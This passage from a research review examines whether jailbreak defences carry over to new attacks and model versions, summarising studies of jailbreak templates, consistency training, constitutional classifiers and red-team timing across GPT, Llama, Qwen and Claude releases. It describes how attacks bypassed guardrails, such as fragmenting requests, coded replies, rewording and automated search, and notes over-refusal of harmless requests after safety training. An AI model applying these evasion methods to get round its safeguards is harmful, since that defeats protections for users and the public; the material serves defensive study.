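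That possibility is directly relevant to the second view, which predicts that a model's profile changes from one version to the next. Feng and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they compared models from four developers rather than successive versions of one model.

### Short-lived templates and lasting weaknesses

One objection to this view is that a template can be short-lived even if the weakness it exploits lasts for years. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by wording, so a role-play template rewritten from scratch would have started a new group even though its idea was old. The groups' short lives therefore show how quickly wordings changed, but are much weaker evidence about how long ideas lasted. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 76 of the 78 templates involved some kind of pretence. The DAN series used the same basic idea throughout, and its last version succeeded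 every time, so any ban OpenAI had placed on the earlier versions had not stopped the idea from working.

Users also carried templates from one model to another. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. This persistence suggests that some templates worked on more than one model, and those written for ChatGPT did work on several other developers' models.

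Piet and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from early 2023, then ran it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The decline was real but slow for a period in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times. When they retrained the classifier every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, against 95.8% for the original, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. This worked because new templates looked much like old ones. If each update had forced users to invent unrelated templates, the classifier would have mislabelled them and then trained on the wrong labels. It did miss most attacks of two automated kinds that were absent from its data.

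Piet and colleagues' dataset probably makes the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat. The researchers simulated daily use by drawing from these templates at random, and about half of the draws favoured those with the most total votes, so older popular templates kept reappearing. Similar wording is also only indirect evidence about a model's weaknesses, since people copy templates whether or not they still work.

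A defender of the second view can accept that some weaknesses last and still argue that the version matters. A weakness is only useful to an attacker who can find a template that exploits it, and each update may make that search longer. If so, an old prompt's failure would reflect a real gain, even if a patient attacker could eventually find a replacement. The histories from 2023 do not show whether updates lengthen the search, because they record the templates people posted and leave out most of the failed attempts in between.

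## The view that newer guardrails stop attacks they were not trained on

Some developers try to train guardrails that will also stop jailbreaks nobody has written yet. They accept that many early fixes were narrow, but blame the training rather than any limit on what a guardrail can learn. They argue that a model or filter that has learned to disregard the wording around a request should also handle wordings it was not trained on.

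Tests of this view differ in what the developer kept out of training, and so in how strongly they can support it. The easiest test puts new harmful requests into jailbreak templates that appeared in training. A harder one uses new templates built on ideas that appeared in training, and the hardest uses a whole family of attacks that was left out. Most of the published evidence comes from the two easier tests.

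### Consistency training

When a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak template, consistency training uses the refusal to correct the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two forms of this training on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight Gemma models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

The researchers took harmful requests from a public dataset and applied several jailbreaks to each one. Some jailbreaks used role-play, some added text before or after the request, and some hid it in a long list of harmless requests. The researchers kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

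The first form, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's replies:

1. The model replies to the plain request with a refusal.
2. The researchers pair this refusal with the wrapped version of the request.
3. They train the model to give the same refusal when it sees the wrapped version.

The training minimises this quantity:

−log P(reply to the plain request | wrapped request)

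It shrinks as the model becomes more likely to treat the wrapped request as it treated the plain one.

The second form, activation consistency training (ACT), works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. It minimises the average squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped request and the original model's activations on the plain one. Irpan and colleagues compared activations only over the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

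Both forms of consistency training in effect aim for a resilience gap of zero, and neither is designed to lower the baseline rate. If a model answers many harmful requests when asked plainly, consistency training could teach it to answer them when they appear in a jailbreak prompt too. Irpan and colleagues filtered their examples to avoid this.

These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two attack sets contain 1,068 and 2,040 prompts. The two harmless sets contain 86 and 105 prompts, all requests that look harmful but are not.

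| Added training | ASR on ClearHarm | ASR on WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

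Preference training, a standard method, rewards the reply to the plain request and penalises the reply to the wrapped one. It did about as well as BCT against the attacks, so the large drop does not require consistency training.

BCT made the model much harder to jailbreak, but it then refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. These requests resemble jailbreaks in style, so BCT probably taught the model partly to recognise that style. Irpan and colleagues report that other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. They also left out the harmless look-alikes that developers normally add to safety training, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation.

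Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of jailbreaks that were used in training and jailbreaks that were not, but did not report the two separately, so the rate on unfamiliar jailbreaks could be much higher than 2.9%. The rate also fell on WildguardTest, which comes from a different dataset. This suggests that some of the protection carries over, though the two datasets may share attack families.

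#### Refusals from the previous generation

The last row of the table comes from an ablation, which repeats an experiment with one component changed. Developers often train new models on replies written by older ones. Irpan and colleagues expected this to harm the newer model, because the old replies may be of lower quality or follow an outdated policy. To test this, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Gemma 3 models on replies from Gemma 2.

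Training on old replies had mixed results. It protected Gemini 2.5 Flash less than training on the model's own replies did, but caused less over-refusal on WildJailbreak. It protected the smaller Gemma 3 model far more, with a ClearHarm attack success rate of 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. On the larger Gemma 3 model, the rates were 6.1% and 11.0%, but the model trained on old replies answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 89.4% for BCT. All three models scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test after training on old replies.

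In the ablation, a model trained on its predecessor's refusals still learned to resist most of the attacks. This is weak evidence against the idea that every fix works only for one version. The ablation did not test whether jailbreaks found on one generation worked on the next.

#### The on-policy variant

BCT trains on replies that the researchers collect once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorise the surface of its training examples. In their variant, the model being trained (the student) writes a new reply to the wrapped request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees only the plain request and assigns a probability to each token of the student's reply. The training reduces the following difference,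 averaged over the replies that the student writes:

log P(token | wrapped request, student) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins a harmful answer, and the teacher assigns it 0.001. The difference in log probability is about 6.4, so training makes that token less likely. If the student assigns 0.3 to a token that begins a refusal and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, and training makes the token more likely. Training applies this correction to whatever the student currently tends to write, including mistakes that a fixed set of replies would not cover.

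Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in role-play or scenario templates and tested them on other requests. With fixed prompts, the new method and BCT both cut attack success rates from 32–38% to 0–4%. The researchers then regenerated the attack by training a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowing it up to 40 attempts per request.

| Model | No added training | BCT | On-policy training |
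|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Han and colleagues give lower BCT figures for the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%.)

BCT and the new method did equally well against the fixed prompts on Qwen3-4B, and only the fresh search showed a difference between them. BCT's 0% on gpt-oss-20b is also less impressive than it looks, because the same training cut that model's score on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%. The model may have become unable to give a useful answer to anything. On-policy training left its score at 88.4%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 80.8% to 59.2%.

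Han and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the protection extends to new requests and newly written prompts, but none that it extends to a family of attacks held out of training. All their fixed attacks used role-play or scenarios, and the attacker model learned from examples of the same kind, so an encoded request, for instance, might still work.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

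Anthropic's approach leaves the model as it is and puts filters around it. The filters learn from a written description of the content to block, so Anthropic does not have to wait for users to supply examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry.
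2. A language model without training to refuse writes many requests and replies for both lists.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, alone and in combination. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.
4. The developers train one classifier on prompts and another on replies, with ordinary harmless text added to limit over-refusal.

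The output classifier has to act while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. Its training minimises a sum of two parts:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting whether the whole reply is harmful)

The first part, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier from losing its general grasp of language. The second part trains it to judge, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the harm score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

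#### Results on unfamiliar attacks

Sharma and colleagues ran one of the few tests that come close to holding out a family of attacks from training. They assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions, using techniques and text transformations they had not used to disguise the training examples. Some attempts were entirely new, and some specifically targeted classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

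This is strong evidence against the claim that guardrails learn only the templates they were trained on, but it has two limits. The test was not fully independent, because Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds on their jailbreak dataset and describe the held-out attempts as a subset of it. All the attempts also concerned one narrow subject that the constitution covered, so the result shows that the classifiers generalised across disguises, but not whether they generalise to harmful requests on other subjects.

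The breadth of the training data mattered, as it had in Peng and colleagues' experiments with imitated jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more kinds of transformation. Larger classifiers also did better, and for prompts they had a smaller difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 testers to attack an earlier prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

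The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would make a product unusable. The most successful testers also tended to exploit the grading, either by rewording harmful questions to look harmless or by producing very long answers that earned marks through their length. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal templates.

When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so almost all the improvement on these prompts came from the classifiers. Both rates without classifiers were low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. All these tests used models from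 2024, and Anthropic has since replaced both the models and the classifiers.

#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of attack that got past the first design. In one, the attacker scatters a request through harmless material and has the model put it back together, so the input classifier receives only fragments. In the other, the model replies in coded language that makes sense only with the prompt. The output classifier could not decode the reply because it read the reply alone.

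These weaknesses came from the design, because each classifier saw only half of the conversation. Training on more examples of particular templates would not have fixed this. Anthropic instead built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The disguises did make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

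Later versions of the filters take less compute to run. In the version Anthropic considers ready for products, every conversation is checked by a probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Earlier research had found internal signs of harm in models that still answered, and the probe uses such signs. On about 7,000 attempts by testers whose work was not used in training, the best probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks.

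A probe reads the activations of one model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic would normally have to fit a new probe for the next model. A guardrail can therefore generalise well across wordings but still be specific to one model version.

Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack four successive guardrail designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

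| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Paid testers found no such attack on the two-stage design, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found none on the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours.

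The trend is encouraging, but it is based on a small number of discoveries. If the final design had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The experts' success against the two-stage design is also a reason for caution, because the final design may not have faced the same people and tools.

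### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI introduced a different approach, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 with its o1 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model learns the provider's safety policy and reasons about how it applies to each request:

1. A model receives a request along with the relevant part of the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
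2. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. They train the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. In a further round of training, the model earns rewards for answers that the judge considers consistent with the policy.

The argument for generalisation is that if the model works out what the user wants and then consults the policy, an unfamiliar disguise should matter only when it stops the model from understanding the request. OpenAI claimed that the method improved behaviour in situations unlike those in training and also reduced over-refusal.

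The past-tense experiment is a problem for this argument, because o1-preview, an early model from that family, sometimes seemed to notice that a request might be harmful and answered anyway. Recognising a harmful request in a new form does little good if the model then misapplies the policy. But these models date from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since.

A current OpenAI product's resistance to attacks is also hard to attribute to policy reasoning alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems also use a fast filter that detects dangerous subjects, such as biology, and sends those conversations to a classifier that uses more compute.

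### Universal jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a red team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team had found universal jailbreaks for every model it had tried to test.

The team took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts this difference at 40 times the expert effort and adds that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours between model generations. These appear to be three accounts of one comparison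 between two models, so they do not show a trend across many releases.

The latest published figure is from May 2026, when *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The task and possibly the provider were different from those in the seven-hour result, so comparing the two times does not show that progress had stalled. Attackers' tools had also improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

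Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training, and sees little sign that greater intelligence is the main cause. In a competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan AI, models with higher scores on a science test were only slightly harder to attack. This evidence counts against the hope that a model will resist jailbreaks simply because it understands requests better. It is not an objection to deliberative alignment, which is a form of targeted training.

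He also found that protection varied greatly by subject. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse, which the provider had singled out for protection, took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. A universal jailbreak for one subject may therefore be weak evidence about protection on another, even in the same snapshot. Jailbreak times also varied across different providers' latest models, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

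### What rising effort can and cannot show

Increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours is a real improvement, because fewer people have the skill and patience for the longer attack and a provider has more time to notice it. Measuring attack time also has an advantage over testing a fixed set of prompts, because the red team keeps looking for an attack that works after the old prompts fail.

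But the ten-minute attack was public, and the team already knew it. If the second provider had done nothing more than block every public attack, the team would have had to invent a new one, and the time would have risen sharply even if the guardrail were no better at stopping new attacks.

The time alone cannot settle this, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker tries one idea every 15 minutes, starting with 28 public ones and then trying new ones. Guardrail A blocks all the public ideas and none of the new ones. Guardrail B has a 28 in 29 chance of blocking any idea, public or new.

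| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first success | 7 hours 15 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes on average |
| Share of new ideas that work | 100% | About 3% |
| Further time to a second success with a different idea | 15 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes on average |

Both guardrails raise the time an attacker needs to find a first jailbreak from minutes to hours, but only B has generalised. Timing a second, unrelated jailbreak would distinguish them, but Davies's comparison gives only one time for each model.

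The model that took five hours to break on biology took only ten minutes on other subjects, so it had not learned to refuse every kind of harmful request however users worded it. Its guardrail could still generalise well across wordings within biology, much as Anthropic's classifiers did for chemical weapons. The strongest evidence for the third view shows generalisation only within a few subjects on which developers have spent heavily, and most of it comes from the developers' own tests.

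## What happens to known jailbreaks when a model is updated

Several research teams have attacked successive releases of the same model, some by reusing a fixed set of prompts and others by generating the attacks again for each release. Most of the studies cover models from before 2025, which providers have since replaced, but one covers three Claude models from 2026.

### Three GPT-3.5 snapshots from 2023

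Shen and colleagues tested the same prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They used 55 templates from the 11 largest groups in their collection and a random sample of 129 from the smaller groups. The questions came from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted.

| Snapshot | Baseline rate | Mean ASR, large groups | Best template, large groups | Mean ASR, small groups | Best template, small groups |
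|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June release hardly affected the templates, although users had been posting them publicly for months. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 templates from the large groups, including the ones that had worked best before, succeeded in less than 10% of attempts.

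The baseline rate barely changed, so the model had not become more cautious about these questions in general. The baseline rate is high because how often the model answers varies so much by category. The March snapshot answered 0.7% of plain questions about fraud and 96.7% of those about political lobbying.

For the large groups, the resilience gap went from 27.5 points in March to −31.3 points in November, so the templates had gone from helping the attacker to triggering refusals. If someone asked the November snapshot 1,000 of these questions plainly, it would answer 416. If they repeated the questions inside an average template, it would answer 103. At least 313 of the questions it answered when asked plainly, about three quarters, would therefore go unanswered inside the template.

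A template can also backfire when the role it assigns doesn't fit the request. In March, some role-play characters declined to write campaign emails because the template had given them a different job, and success on political lobbying fell from 96.7% without a template to 89.6% with one. This mismatch cannot explain the collapse in November, because the same templates had worked on the two earlier snapshots.

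Poor instruction-following is a better alternative explanation and may have contributed to the fall, but something in the November system was probably reacting to the jailbreak templates themselves. A template is a long list of instructions, so a model that follows instructions poorly might resist it by accident. Liu and colleagues found in *Robustness Over Time* that the November snapshot often ignored the requested answer format. It scored 18.9% on a simple test of whether sentences were positive or negative, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for two other GPT-3.5 snapshots. But poor instruction-following would not explain why the snapshot refused a simple sum inside the failed templates.

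The small groups' mean success rate fell by 75%, compared with 85% for the large groups, and three of their templates still worked more than 80% of the time. This would be expected if OpenAI had worked mainly from the best-known templates. But a list of exact prompts would probably have missed most of the obscure ones, so the safeguard more likely responded to features that many templates share, such as stock phrases or a typical layout.

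### Rewording the failed templates

Shen and colleagues then reworded the templates from the large groups and tried them on the November snapshot. They used automatic translation into Chinese and back, paraphrases by a language model, and random typing errors.

| Rewording | Mean ASR | Best template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Paraphrase, first version | 37.6% | 68.7% |
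| Paraphrase, second version | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

The highest scores can be compared with what the templates had lost since March:

recovered by the best template = (85.7 − 47.7) ÷ (99.8 − 47.7) = 73%

recovered on average = (38.8 − 10.3) ÷ (68.5 − 10.3) = 49%

A few typing errors don't change what the user is asking for, so the recovery suggests that the fix depended partly on wording.

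The 73% figure is less reliable than it looks because it compares the highest score in each test, and these scores are not all from the same template. The templates that did best on the older snapshots were among those that fell below 10% in November, so the 47.7% came from a different template. The reworded scores may also be the best of several attempts, which would make them higher than what an attacker would get by rewording once. Shen and colleagues counted how many rewordings it took to beat the original score, and the average was between seven and ten.

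Even the best mean success rate for the reworded templates, 38.8%, is slightly below the 41.6% baseline for plain questions. Rewording largely stopped the templates from triggering refusals, but some of the 49% recovery could come from questions the model would have answered without a jailbreak. The best reworded template is stronger evidence of a bypass, because it succeeded 44 percentage points more often than plain questions did.

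It is also unclear how much the rewording changed the templates' strength in general, because the results cover only the November snapshot. If errors in 5% of words would have cut the mean success rate in March from 68.5% to 45%, the reworded templates would have regained about 82% of what they could have lost. If the errors would have raised the March rate to 90%, the share regained would be about 36%. Running the reworded templates on the March snapshot would have shown which estimate was closer.

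The experiment is therefore partial evidence that the fix was narrow. Takemoto (2024) tested the same November snapshot in *All in How You Ask for It*. Searching for new wordings got answers to 81.0% of questions, trying 24 existing jailbreaks on each question got answers to 51.3%, and repeating the plain question got answers to 34.4%.

### Later GPT snapshots

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through their aliases every two weeks in early 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. Human-written templates and most re-encodings then largely stopped working on GPT-3.5, but three automated searches, which rewrite prompts until one succeeds, worked about as well as before.

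The tests of human-written and re-encoded prompts used fixed prompts. The searches are harder to classify, because Chu and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the searches every fortnight. Either the old machine-written prompts still worked, or new ones were still easy to find. In both cases, the update blocked publicly known templates much more effectively than prompts found by search.

GPT-4's alias pointed to the same snapshot throughout, so it served as an accidental control. Its results barely changed, apart from small declines for one human-written template and one encoding. The shift in GPT-3.5 therefore probably came from the new snapshot rather than from a change in how the researchers tested or judged the replies.

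The fortnightly tests did not cover the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 because the alias skipped it. Liu and colleagues tested the snapshots by name with the same three searches and found the January 2024 snapshot weaker than the November one. Together with Chu and colleagues' results, this suggests that OpenAI's January release kept its protection against known templates but lost some of its protection against new prompts.

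GPT-4 did not improve steadily either. Of the four snapshots Liu and colleagues tested, the one from January 2024 resisted all three searches best, but the next one, from April, was the worst against the search that mutates human-written templates. But the latest GPT-4o snapshot they tested, from November 2024, generally did better than its predecessors.

These may not have been regenerated attacks. Liu and colleagues say in one place that they wrote the attacks with other models and then ran them on every version, which would be a fixed-prompt test, but in another they describe searches that use the target model's replies. The results are also less independent than they appear, since the teams led by Shen, Chu and Liu all included researchers from CISPA, a German security research centre, and used some of the same questions.

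### Three releases of Llama

The clearest contrast between the two kinds of test comes from Meta's open-weight Llama models. Chu and colleagues put 160 questions to the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned weights). They ran the human-written templates unchanged, but repeated each search against each model. These are averages of their results for similar methods:

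| Attack | Kind of test | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline rate) | | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three human-written templates | Fixed-prompt | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Two searches that mutate human-written templates | Regenerated | 49.5% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| Two searches that use the model's internal calculations | Regenerated | 50.5% | 46% | 44% |
| Two searches in which a language model rewrites the prompt | Regenerated | 46% | 46.5% | 42% |
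| One random search for text to add to a template | Regenerated | 88% | 88% | 55% |

The human-written templates worked poorly on Llama 2, doing worse than plain questions, and stopped working altogether on its successors. The success rates of most of the searches fell by only a few points between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The random search was an exception. It worked as well on Llama 3 as on Llama 2, but its success rate then fell by more than a third on Llama 3.1.

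Some fixed methods, however, became more effective between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The success rate of translating prompts into a language with little training data rose from 8% to 21%, and that of combining encoding with formatting instructions rose from 6% to 21%. Both rates are still below the baseline, but the increases fit Wei and colleagues' prediction that new abilities bring new weaknesses.

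The baseline rate complicates the comparison. It rose between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which shrank the resilience gap for the language-model searches from 15 points to 7.5, and then to 3, even though their success rate hardly changed. Many of the 160 questions were also mild. The eight models in the study answered plain questions about political activities 86% of the time.

The results for more serious subjects avoid much of this problem, because models seldom answer those questions plainly. In another fixed-prompt test on these subjects, Chu and colleagues took prompts that nine search methods had produced to attack a different model, Vicuna, and ran them unchanged on the Llama models. The table compares the results for these prompts with the average for all attacks made for each Llama model.

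| Subject | Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | Unchanged prompts from Vicuna | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| | Attacks made for each model | 30% | 21% | 19% |
| Physical harm | Unchanged prompts from Vicuna | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Attacks made for each model | 19% | 22% | 19% |
| Terrorist content | Unchanged prompts from Vicuna | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| | Attacks made for each model | 16% | 12% | 9% |

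Attacks made for Llama 3 succeeded between 12% and 22% of the time across the three subjects, but testing only the unchanged prompts would have made the model look almost immune. These averages include the human-written templates, which hardly ever worked, so the searches alone must have done better. On physical harm, the average success rate did not change over two new releases. There were only ten questions per subject, however, so small changes between versions may be noise.

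Two studies disagree about how Llama 3 compares with Llama 2, which is another reason not to rely on small changes. Chu and colleagues found Llama 3 more resistant to the search that mutates templates, with the search's success rate falling from 41% to 31%, but Liu and colleagues found it less resistant. Liu and colleagues found Llama 3 more resistant to the other two searches, while Chu and colleagues found that the success rate fell by two percentage points for one and rose by three for the other.

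Another weakness of Liu and colleagues' scores for Llama is that some replies counted as refusals may have failed to answer the question for other reasons. In their results, almost every version refused nearly all the plain questions, including the original Llama, which Meta released without training it to refuse.

### Qwen models and plain requests

Liu and colleagues also tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, up to Qwen3 from 2025. They compared refusals of plain questions with refusals of prompts optimised by the three searches.

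Among the smallest models, with about 7 billion parameters, newer versions refused more plain questions and more optimised jailbreak prompts. The newest 32-billion-parameter model refused more plain questions than its predecessors but was easier to jailbreak with optimised prompts. The upgraded 72-billion-parameter models also refused nearly all plain questions but were no safer against prompts found by search. For these larger models, a developer who measured only refusals of plain questions would have seen progress, although the upgrades gave no added protection against an attacker with a search tool.

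This pattern does not always occur. When Liu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model extra training on about 20,000 safety examples, it refused both plain and optimised prompts more often but did worse on three ordinary classification tasks. Training can therefore improve resistance to optimised prompts, but it does not always improve refusals of plain questions as well.

### Eleven methods on twelve models

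The broadest recent comparison supports the view that newer models are harder to jailbreak. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harmful questions and tried 11 jailbreak methods with each question on four Llama and eight GPT models. The methods included role-play, disguised requests, past-tense rewriting and conversations over several turns. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within the same model family, and the team concluded that safety training had improved.

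The way the researchers made the prompts weakens that conclusion. To save money and treat the methods equally, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini whenever a method needed a model to develop prompts against. The comparison therefore mainly tests fixed prompts, with newer models facing attacks shaped by older models' replies. Those attacks would probably succeed less often on newer models even if searching for new prompts against each model still worked as well as before.

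Huang and colleagues also found that small models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than large ones because they could not follow the more complicated prompts. Their judge counted only complete answers as successful jailbreaks, whereas they found that Chu and colleagues' judge often wrongly accepted replies that merely sounded willing.

### Three Claude models in 2026

The most recent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used the institute's own attack software on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests covering ten broad subjects. An attack counted as successful only if at least four out of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

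The study reports 1,315 successful attempts against Opus 4.8, 620 against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1. These totals are not comparable, because it made about 66,000 to 67,000 attempts against each of the first two models and only 15,652 against Fable 5.1. It ran one persuasion attempt and one tree search per request on all three models, so those results can be compared fairly.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
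|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The first row shows a fixed-prompt test of six well-known kinds of disguise, including the role-play that ChatGPT users relied on in 2023. The disguises almost never worked in 46,956 attempts against each of the two models.

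The tree search is a regenerated attack, in which an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and rewrites the others based on the replies. The persuasion attack falls between the two kinds of test because the attacker model writes a new prompt for every request, often with an invented purpose or authority, but gets only one attempt and no feedback.

On this evidence, a direct successor was easier to jailbreak than the model it replaced, though its guardrail was stronger on some subjects. Persuasion on criminal and economic requests succeeded 0.5% of the time on Fable 5 and 15.7% on Fable 5.1. On child safety, the success rate of the tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

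The main objection is that the attacker changed along with the target. Franco used one open-weight Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1 some months later, so part of the increase might come from a more skilful attacker. Franco replies that a better attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and the tree search became less than twice as successful.

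That reply is not convincing. A tree search can repair a poor first prompt but one-shot persuasion cannot, so better writing could matter far more in one-shot persuasion. The improvement on child safety is a better argument, because a stronger attacker would be unlikely to make the target look safer. Franco considers only the direction of the change reliable, and notes that nobody has yet run the newer attacker against Fable 5, a test that would settle the question.

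Missing replies also affect the comparison. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a reply, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage disappears. The study reports at one point that the remaining difference between the two Fable models is zero, but its own figures show a gap of 2.4 percentage points. For persuasion, the corresponding rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, so the large difference between the two Fable models remains.

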